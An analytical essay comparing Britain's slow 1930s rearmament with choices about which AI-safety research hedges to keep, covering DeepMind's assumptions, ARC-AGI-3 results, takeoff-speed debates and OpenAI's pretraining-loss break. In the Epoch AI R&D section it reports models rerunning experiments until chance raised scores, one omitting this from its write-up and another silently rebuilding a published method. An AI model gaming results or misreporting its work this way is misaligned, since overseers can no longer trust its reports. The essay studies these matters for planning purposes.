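The British forces had much to rebuild. Total defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later, as the wartime forces went home, and to £102 million in 1932. Postan describes the effects. The army spent about £2 million a year on weapons and stores. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. Britain had at least four great private arms firms in 1913 and one in 1934. The shipbuilding workforce halved between the early 1920s and 1935, though mainly because of a long depression in the industry.

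In *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the history, Postan shows how slowly rearmament began. When the cabinet cancelled the rule, it warned the forces that the Depression still limited what they could spend. It did not order a full study of their deficiencies until November 1933. Gibbs describes how ministers then kept trying until July 1935 to complete plans from the 1920s that were already out of date. They adopted the first programmes designed for the new dangers early in 1936, almost four years into the warning period.

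Even then, they tried not to disturb ordinary business. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) recounts that Neville Chamberlain, who ran the Treasury until he became prime minister in 1937, raised military spending cautiously. Churchill, who was out of government, wanted a supply ministry with compulsory powers and suggested in July 1936 that arms might take as much as 30% of industrial capacity. Spending on the forces eventually rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

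Some equipment arrived fairly quickly once the government ordered it. The army had a design for a modern anti-tank gun in the early 1930s but ordered none until December 1935, and the first arrived 16 months later. Skilled workers took longer to replace. By the spring of 1938 aircraft firms had enough machinery and floor space to build 12,000 aircraft in two years, but they could not train people fast enough, even though Britain had over a million and a half unemployed. That autumn the Air Ministry's head of production found that the industry needed to grow from about 60,000 workers to more than 180,000 in four months. The firms could absorb only about 8% more workers each month, so tripling the workforce would take over a year.

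The ministry partly overcame the problem by having the firms subcontract at least 35% of their outstanding orders. In March 1939 the industry delivered 712 aircraft against a planned 504. *Planning and Profits* (2018) describes shortages of both skills and plant among naval suppliers by 1937, with severe bottlenecks in large guns and armour plate.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the rule. They once thought it had given the Treasury control of defence spending from the start. In the 1980s John Ferris showed that it had little effect on the forces' policies before 1924, but that it helped the Treasury restrain them between 1925 and 1932. Some now think its effect was modest even in the later 1920s. Gibbs also blames the shortage of money and the hopeful view of foreign affairs that made the rule acceptable.

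*Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, offers another explanation. Ordinary firms had mass-produced weapons during the First World War, so officials planning for the next war came to see specialist arms makers as less important. If this is right, part of the mistake was thinking that industry could quickly restart weapons production.

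In the 1920s Britain needed to preserve its ability to design and build new weapons more than it needed to keep its forces fully equipped. In 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that the Spitfire and the Wellington would soon make obsolete. The Air Ministry cheaply preserved the ability to design and build aircraft by sharing its few orders among about sixteen firms, though one of them, Westland, at one point made steel beer barrels to stay in business. Postan thinks the links between the ministry and these firms later proved most valuable. For tanks, Britain relied on a few designers at a single company, and in 1936 the army classed 304 of its 375 tanks as obsolete.

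### Assumption-based planning

British ministers at least wrote their assumption down. Few organisations write down all their important assumptions, according to *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993). In it, Dewar, Builder and colleagues describe a planning method they developed at RAND for the US Army. The army's long-range planners had been extrapolating trends, which is a poor guide in very uncertain times.

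Users of the method first list the assumptions behind an existing plan, then narrow the list to those whose failure would change the plan significantly. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

The planners then ask which assumptions could plausibly fail during the planning period. They should include unlikely failures. The US Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have looked like the most plausible way for this to change.

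To stop people extrapolating from the news, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the army was now for. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, showed which changes they thought would matter.

For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose *signposts*, observable events they name in advance that would reopen the question. The oil company Shell, for example, was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would be profitable only if gas stayed expensive. If the Soviet Union opened to the West, cheap Soviet gas could enter Europe. Shell's planners therefore identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan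 his chief economic adviser.

Signposts are rarely this clear. Dewar and colleagues considered how the army would know that the United Nations was taking over America's role as policeman. They thought the evidence would be ambiguous even if the UN stepped in to settle three of the next four conflicts.

Planners also choose *shaping actions*, which are meant to control whether the assumption fails, and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it does. These can conflict. Someone who meets a wild animal may prevent an attack by standing still and looking fierce, but if she backs away to get a head start, she may provoke one.

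To decide which actions to take now, Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning is likely to come early enough for the action to work. If no warning is likely, they ask whether the organisation could still act in time after the assumption had failed. If waiting is unsafe, planners should consider acting at once. Shell's planners thought oil might become a commodity traded like any other. A trading system usually takes years to design, so Shell began early and had one running when the oil price collapsed.

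There is little evidence that the method gives better results than others. The Shell examples come from a book by Peter Schwartz, an advocate of scenario planning, and companies whose scenarios were useless have less reason to write about them. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. But they ask the right questions about timing. The Ten Year Rule had an annual review, yet when the cabinet cancelled it there was no up-to-date plan for rearming.

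### Which AI hedges restart slowly

People who plan for AI can ask the same questions about the hedges they are considering dropping. Hedges that depend on trained specialists are among the slowest to restore, because a new researcher needs years of training, usually from people who already know the subject. If a funder closes the few groups working on an unfashionable approach to AI safety, their members will find other jobs, and there may be nobody to teach their successors.

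Institutions are slow to rebuild as well. A government can announce a new AI inspectorate in a day, but it will need legal powers, experienced staff and working relations with the companies it inspects. Verification hardware, meaning devices that would help check whether countries were obeying an agreement on AI, has to be designed, tested against people trying to cheat, manufactured and installed. Half-built hardware is also nearly useless as a hedge, since a prototype cannot check a country's data centres.

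Work on written plans can restart quickly. A draft treaty costs almost nothing to store, and someone who understands it could update it in weeks. Funding can also return quickly if a donor has money in reserve and is willing to decide. But restoring a budget does not bring back the people it used to pay for, just as the Air Ministry's orders did not produce trained workers.

So a planner who wants to save money might keep only a small core of the parts that are slow to rebuild. Suppose the warning time in the earlier example is a quarter of the restart time. Keeping the whole hedge then adds 4.5 units for a cost of 4, a net gain of 0.5. If she could instead keep a few specialists for a fifth of the cost, and they would halve the restart time, the rebuilt hedge would save 30 units instead of 15. That adds 1.5 units on average for a cost of 0.8, a net gain of 0.7, so the small core is the better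 choice.

She should also be careful about estimating future warning times from past ones. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a warning that would once have given her two years might give her a few months. AI might help her redraft a plan or write software faster, but it would probably do less to help legislators pass a law sooner or rival governments trust each other's inspectors sooner.

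## The assumption that deep learning will lead to AGI

Some of the specialists who would be hardest to replace study kinds of AI that nobody has built. Their research is valuable mainly if AGI comes from something other than today's methods. Those methods are based on neural networks, which are layers of simple units. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a network that takes in the pixels of a photo of a dog at its lowest layer and outputs the breed at its highest. A language model is a network that learns from text by repeatedly predicting the missing last word of a passage. Developers then improve it through reinforcement learning, letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever earned a high score.

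### Three claims of different strength

People who say that deep learning will lead to AGI may mean only that AGI will use neural networks trained on large amounts of data. A system trained entirely on video would fit that description. A stronger claim is that AGI will grow out of today's language models, with more reinforcement learning. The strongest is that this will happen without any new core idea, so that companies need only more computing power, more data and many small improvements. Someone who thinks language models will reach AGI, but only once researchers find a way for them to keep learning after training, accepts the second claim and rejects the third.

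A planner has to be less confident in stronger claims about how AGI will be built. She might be 97% sure that AGI will use neural networks, 80% sure that it will come from language models, and 55% sure that it will need no new core idea. If she cites the 97% to justify funding only research on language models, she is using her confidence in one claim to support a decision that depends on a less certain one.

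Different safety plans also depend on different claims. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues rely on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge whether another AI's actions are good. This could work for almost any system that developers train with feedback, so it depends on little more than the weakest claim. Some other researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Their method depends on AGI coming from language models, because it would not work on a system that did not reason in words.

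One part of the DeepMind plan comes close to needing the strongest claim. A system that forms new concepts while it works might end up pursuing goals other than those its developers trained into it. Shah and colleagues call this goal drift and leave it for later. In April 2025 they thought that AI would probably lag far behind people at learning new things on the spot, and that the necessary reasoning might not arise without significant changes to the networks' design. They named ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, as a test of this skill and advised developers to keep watching it.

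### The argument from inputs

Shah and colleagues support their assumption about the current paradigm with six claims. Three are reasons to think progress won't stall before 2030: computing power, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, they can plausibly keep growing at the same rate, and more of them will make AI more capable.

The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Meanwhile, the amount needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Together these trends multiply effective computing power by about eleven each year. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Sevilla and colleagues, who looked for shortages of electricity, chips and data and concluded that a training run in 2030 could plausibly use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Shah and colleagues are less sure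 that the extra power will keep producing meaningfully better AI, though they would be surprised if it did not.

The other three claims are that deep learning has a head start over rival methods in money and trained staff, that its success gives people little reason to invest in alternatives, and that no alternative looks nearly as promising. These are good reasons to expect companies to stay with deep learning, but they don't show that it will lead to AGI. They are also weak if a rival method needs little computing power, since a company's stock of chips would then give it only a small advantage.

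### The results of 2026

ARC-AGI was for years the standard example of something that people find easy and AI finds hard. In its third version, released in March 2026, the player faces an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the designers wanted the new version to require exploration, planning and memory, whereas earlier versions tested reasoning about fixed puzzles. At its release, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, took poor results on a preview version as evidence that AI could not learn autonomously.

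That conclusion was out of date within six months. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to scores quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

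The gap between the setups shows how much the models depend on the software that handles their memory. This is hardly an argument against the DeepMind assumption, because Shah and colleagues count such software as part of the current paradigm. A high score also didn't require a giant company's resources. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a freely available language model that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours, running on a single graphics processor without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any one component. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

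Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. OpenAI also says that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, as someone who expects AGI to come from language models would have predicted. It is harder to tell whether the model needed a new core idea. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders know little about how it works. The year's results therefore give more support to the claim that language models can keep improving than to the claim that they can do so without new ideas.

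### The dissenters

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That majority is too large for a planner to dismiss. But the question was about scaling up, so someone who expected language models to lead to AGI with one new idea could have given the same answer. The respondents also gave their views well over a year before the results on ARC-AGI-3.

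Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each word a model writes has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, only 37% of hundred-word answers will be right, and almost no thousand-word ones. He also argues that text contains too little of what animals learn by seeing and acting. He proposes training a neural network on video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. LeCun therefore accepts that AGI will use neural networks but disputes the role of language models.

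His argument about errors has aged badly. It assumes that a model cannot notice and correct its own mistakes, but a model with that limitation would be unlikely to solve very hard mathematical problems. His claim that language models have no model of the world has also weakened. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses explicit symbols in this way, called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating", though he asks how robust the ability is outside such games. LeCun's point about the physical world still holds, but it matters more for robots than for AI that does cognitive work.

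Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that a language model learns what a person would write but doesn't learn from what happens next, whereas an animal acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life. Shah and colleagues quote Sutton in support of their assumption, because he has long argued that general methods which exploit computing power work best in the end. The kind of AI he favours fits their definition of the paradigm, which includes any large-scale learning and search, but it doesn't fit the narrower claim that AGI will come from language models.

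Models have begun to learn from experience, at least over short periods. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Frieder's agents also learned as they played. They tested guesses about the rules and recorded in files what they had confirmed or ruled out. But their networks did not change during the games, so they had to reread their notes to use what they had learned earlier. Nobody yet knows whether such notes can replace years of practice in a profession.

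Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it learns as the human brain does. He points out that people invented science and industry without anyone to copy, and he doubts that language models can do the same. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* argues that a small group might discover a brain-like learning method that needs only modest computing power, and that the resulting AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. If he is right, the head start that Shah and colleagues describe would offer little protection, and safety researchers would have almost no warning. AI has helped to solve open mathematical problems, which is evidence that language models can make important discoveries. It is weaker evidence about other fields, where computers often can't check the answers.

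### Work that nobody can mark automatically

This objection has held up best through 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think most tests of that automation measure the wrong thing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies designed to test it better. Researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the experts who reviewed their papers rejected both.

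Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more controlled test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each was given 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, and had no internet access.

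By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar running times, it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Sol left this out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably memorised the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments.

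Results are similar for ordinary office work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch's work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The gap might last because reinforcement learning needs a score. A computer can score a proof or a finished game almost instantly, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. If reinforcement learning improves only what developers can score, language models could surpass every mathematician and still fall short of AGI. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards high scores.

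But a failure in October 2026 is weak evidence of a permanent limit. In March, AI also seemed unable to learn an unfamiliar game without instructions. Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Two rejected papers and one failed reinvention are also a small sample. They justify real doubt about whether language models will reach AGI, but they are very little evidence against neural networks in general.

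### Whether automated research would replace the paradigm

Language models might become good enough at AI research to invent their own replacement. The claim that they lead to AGI would then be true, but the most powerful systems would be of a kind safety researchers had never studied. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to do much the same work as human ones for the foreseeable future. Yet two of their reasons for expecting language models not to be replaced, scarce expertise and weak incentives, apply mainly to people. A company with thousands of capable automated researchers could assign some of them to an unfashionable approach without recruiting or retraining anyone.

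In late 2026, AI was speeding up research but doing little of this kind of invention. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that, compared with 2024, GPT-6.2 Astra is as useful as giving each OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer. That is a lot of help, but engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar distinction between deep and shallow improvements. Its main example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep human contribution was Muon, a new method that cut training time by 21%. In a separate task, an AI system wrote code for graphics processors that ran more than 15% better than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

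SDPO is an improvement within deep learning, so a model that cannot match it is unlikely to invent a replacement for deep learning soon. The danger is that the abilities that would let AI invent a new paradigm would also let it develop one quickly, leaving little warning. Automated researchers could also help with safety work, probably most with work that a computer can check.

### Which hedges to keep

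Three main lines of research are hedges against AGI coming from something other than language models.

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical results that would apply to any AI, however developers build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main organization doing this work, parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. Small groups and individuals continue the work, largely on grants. Newcomers need strong mathematics and a sense of which questions matter, and few people can teach that sense, so a reasonable guess is that restarting the field would take five years.

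Safety research for brain-like AI is smaller still. Byrnes, who works at the non-profit Astera Institute, has written much of it, including an introductory course. His successors could start from that course, but they would need several years to learn enough neuroscience and machine learning to go beyond it.

Work on formal guarantees has had more money. In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, had a budget of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The idea is to describe part of the world mathematically and require a proof that an AI's actions will stay within agreed limits. AI can now write many proofs quickly, so the proof-writing could restart within weeks. It is slower, open-ended work to decide on the limits and check that the mathematical description is accurate.

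We can apply the threshold rule to these hedges using the earlier credences. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of AGI would do 100 units of harm if nobody had prepared for it, and the 20% chance that AGI will not come from language models includes a 10% chance that it will be brain-like. The other figures are guesses. The table also includes research on AI that uses no neural networks, for comparison.

| Hedge | Chance of needing it | Loss averted if needed | Average saving | Cost |
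|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research for AI without neural networks | 3% | 20 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Safety research for brain-like AI | 10% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Formal guarantees | 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The planner should drop the research on AI without neural networks and keep the research on brain-like AI, which on average saves twice its cost. If she expected enough warning to rebuild half of the brain-like AI research, the average saving would fall to 1 unit and she would only break even. Byrnes expects very little warning, so anyone who takes his scenario seriously enough to pay for this research should also keep it running.

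The case for agent foundations is weaker. The research is worth doing only if it would avert more than 5 units of the loss, and a sceptic could fairly object that developers have used little of the theory so far. AI that proves theorems may strengthen the case by reducing the resources the research needs, but only if somebody still knows which theorems would be useful.

Formal guarantees fail the test if they are valued only as a hedge. But a reliable check on an AI's actions would also be valuable if AGI came from language models. If that benefit is worth more than 1 of the 3 units, the planner should keep the whole programme. Otherwise, she could keep the few people who work on the limits and the mathematical descriptions, and postpone the proofs until she needs them.

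She also gives a 45% chance that AGI will need a new core idea, much higher than any chance in the table. In more than half of those cases the AGI would still be a language model, perhaps one that goes on learning after its training. Researchers who already work on language models can prepare for that by testing whether a model's goals stay the same as it builds up weeks of notes and experience, so she doesn't need a separate field for it. Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift because AI was poor at learning on the spot, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are a good reason for Google DeepMind to take up the problem now.

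## The assumption that progress will be gradual

Google DeepMind's plan puts off some problems on the assumption that progress will be gradual. But AI learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within six months, so planners need to know how much time gradual progress would leave them.

### Steep curves and jumps

Writers on AI use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Progress during takeoff is *gradual* if laws, institutions and safety research can keep up. It is *fast* if capabilities climb steeply along a curve that people could have predicted from earlier results, and *discontinuous* if they jump far above the earlier trend. The table gives monthly scores for three imaginary AI systems on the same test.

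| Type of progress | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Fast | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Discontinuous | 10 | 12 | 14 | 160 | 162 | 164 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a score of 150. The gradual system takes almost six years to get there, the fast one takes four months and the discontinuous one takes three. A planner who had seen the fast system's first three scores could have guessed the rest, but the discontinuous system's earlier scores gave no sign that it would reach 160. Even with the fast system, a correct guess in month 2 would hardly help her if her safeguard takes a year to build.

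Progress can also be smooth by one measure and abrupt by another. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points each time its developer uses ten times as much computing power, which normally happens once a year. Then a huge data centre opens, and within a month the developer is using a hundred times as much, so the score rises by 10 points. The scores still lie on a straight line when plotted against computing power on a logarithmic scale, but two years' worth of progress has happened in a month.

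Planners need progress to be gradual in calendar time, because that is how they measure how long their hedges take to restart. Google DeepMind's continuity assumption is only that capabilities will grow smoothly relative to inputs, and AI that does research could multiply those inputs. Even if the assumption holds, a safety team could have only a month to do work it had expected to do in a year.

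### Jumps in other technologies

In 2020 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, published a study of jumps in the history of technology. They measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the world's longest bridge had been growing by 10 metres a year and a new bridge beat the trend by 300 metres, the jump would count as 30 years.

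AI Impacts found ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. These included the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb, and a material that broke the temperature record for superconductors in 1987. Ten is not many for several thousand years of technology, and it may even overstate how common jumps are, because people had suggested some of the trends to AI Impacts for seeming to contain one.

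The atomic bomb gives little reassurance that progress will be gradual, though. Its gain in explosive power per kilogram was equal to thousands of years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost was weak. Judged by cost, the bomb might have looked like a continuation of the trend, but people in a city within range of a single bomber had good reason to see it as a jump. Before asking whether AI progress will jump, a planner has to choose a measure that tracks what she is afraid of.

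### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument for gradual progress in AI is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history.

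He mainly argues that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that can transform the world. Many companies are looking for profitable uses of AI, so the slightly worse system will already have changed a great deal. If he is right, people will see large effects before the most dangerous systems exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects much more abrupt progress. He notes that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, in which a small, smooth change can have a sudden effect. If each splitting atom causes on average 0.99 others to split, the reaction dies away, but at 1.01 it grows until something stops it.

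Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a small change could later produce a large gain in that ability. AI companies select their systems for usefulness, so they should find such gains earlier. This is a good answer if many companies are working on the methods that would produce those gains, but it is weaker for a method that few of them are trying to build, such as the brain-like learning that worries Byrnes.

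When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, they had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected similar things in the years before takeoff. They did disagree about whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This update is modest, and the early success is stronger evidence that progress is fast than that it will jump suddenly.

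Shah and colleagues broadly agree with Christiano. They draw on theoretical arguments, the record of other technologies and how AI's results have so far followed its inputs. This supports their own assumption fairly well, but most of it concerns the relation between inputs and results, so planners cannot use it to predict how fast the inputs will grow once AI does much of the research.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks takeoff speed is an unclear concept. He finds Christiano's definition arbitrary and sees no reason to think separately about the futures that meet it. He also thinks people attach other beliefs to the phrase "slow takeoff", for example that the public will realize what is happening in time or that AI will be easier to align. He would rather ask how many months will separate two milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research.

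Larsen's version, a list of dates, is more useful to a planner, who can compare a number of months directly with the time a safeguard takes to build. Someone trying to understand why people disagree could fairly object that the list hides the reasons behind the dates, and that the disagreement over smooth or sharp progress has been central to AI safety for about a decade.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

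In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on *pretraining* that make it possible to test some of this. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The tester then averages the loss over a long text.

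Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare this number between companies and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures mean that the typical probability given to the right piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

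In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. OpenAI had measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training. The lines fit best with the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

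In the nine months after the break, the loss fell by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' yardstick, this put OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend, whereas the atomic bomb was a century ahead of its trend. On this evidence, progress accelerated sharply without being discontinuous, since the gain was much smaller than the bomb's and came through a series of models instead of in one leap.

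The figure of seven is imprecise, as METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Thirteen data points are also not many for fitting two lines and a break. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out.

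OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and its figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some real progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper by comparison. The change could hardly have caused the fall itself, which came two years later.

The break may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in about March 2026 it finished a model that applied two years of research at once. On this account, OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power for several larger training runs. gw does not claim to know this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If OpenAI had made the same total progress steadily since 2022, its loss would have fallen by about 0.05 a year, with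 no visible break.

Anthropic's figures fit this account fairly well. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

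But rapid progress leaves people little time to respond, even when it is only catching up. OpenAI's delayed research and idle chips are a real example of what happens in the imaginary data centre, where progress is smooth per unit of input but concentrated in a short period. Outsiders cannot check how smooth OpenAI's progress was per unit of input, because its chart does not plot the losses against the computing power used in training, which Raschka would like to see.

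### Breaks in other measures

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but on a general index of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that for open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as it does at the frontier, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Loss may therefore capture only about half of the improvement in capability.

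Epoch AI's general index combines the results of many tests into one score. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score to date rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three, and that the best description was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

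An acceleration at one company can look like an acceleration across the whole field. In the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the acceleration of that year happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its speed once. Anthropic then caught up with the leader, but the frontier did not move four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was just the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there later than at OpenAI.

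Neither the general index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from METR's researchers. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use a long written answer, and improvements in this can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. If OpenAI gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, its overall progress could have been steady even though each source of it came in bursts.

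METR's time horizon provides similar evidence for 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from a little over threefold to more than sixfold. Greenblatt had thought a leap possible that year but saw no very large jumps, even though several companies had trained models on a much larger scale than GPT-4.

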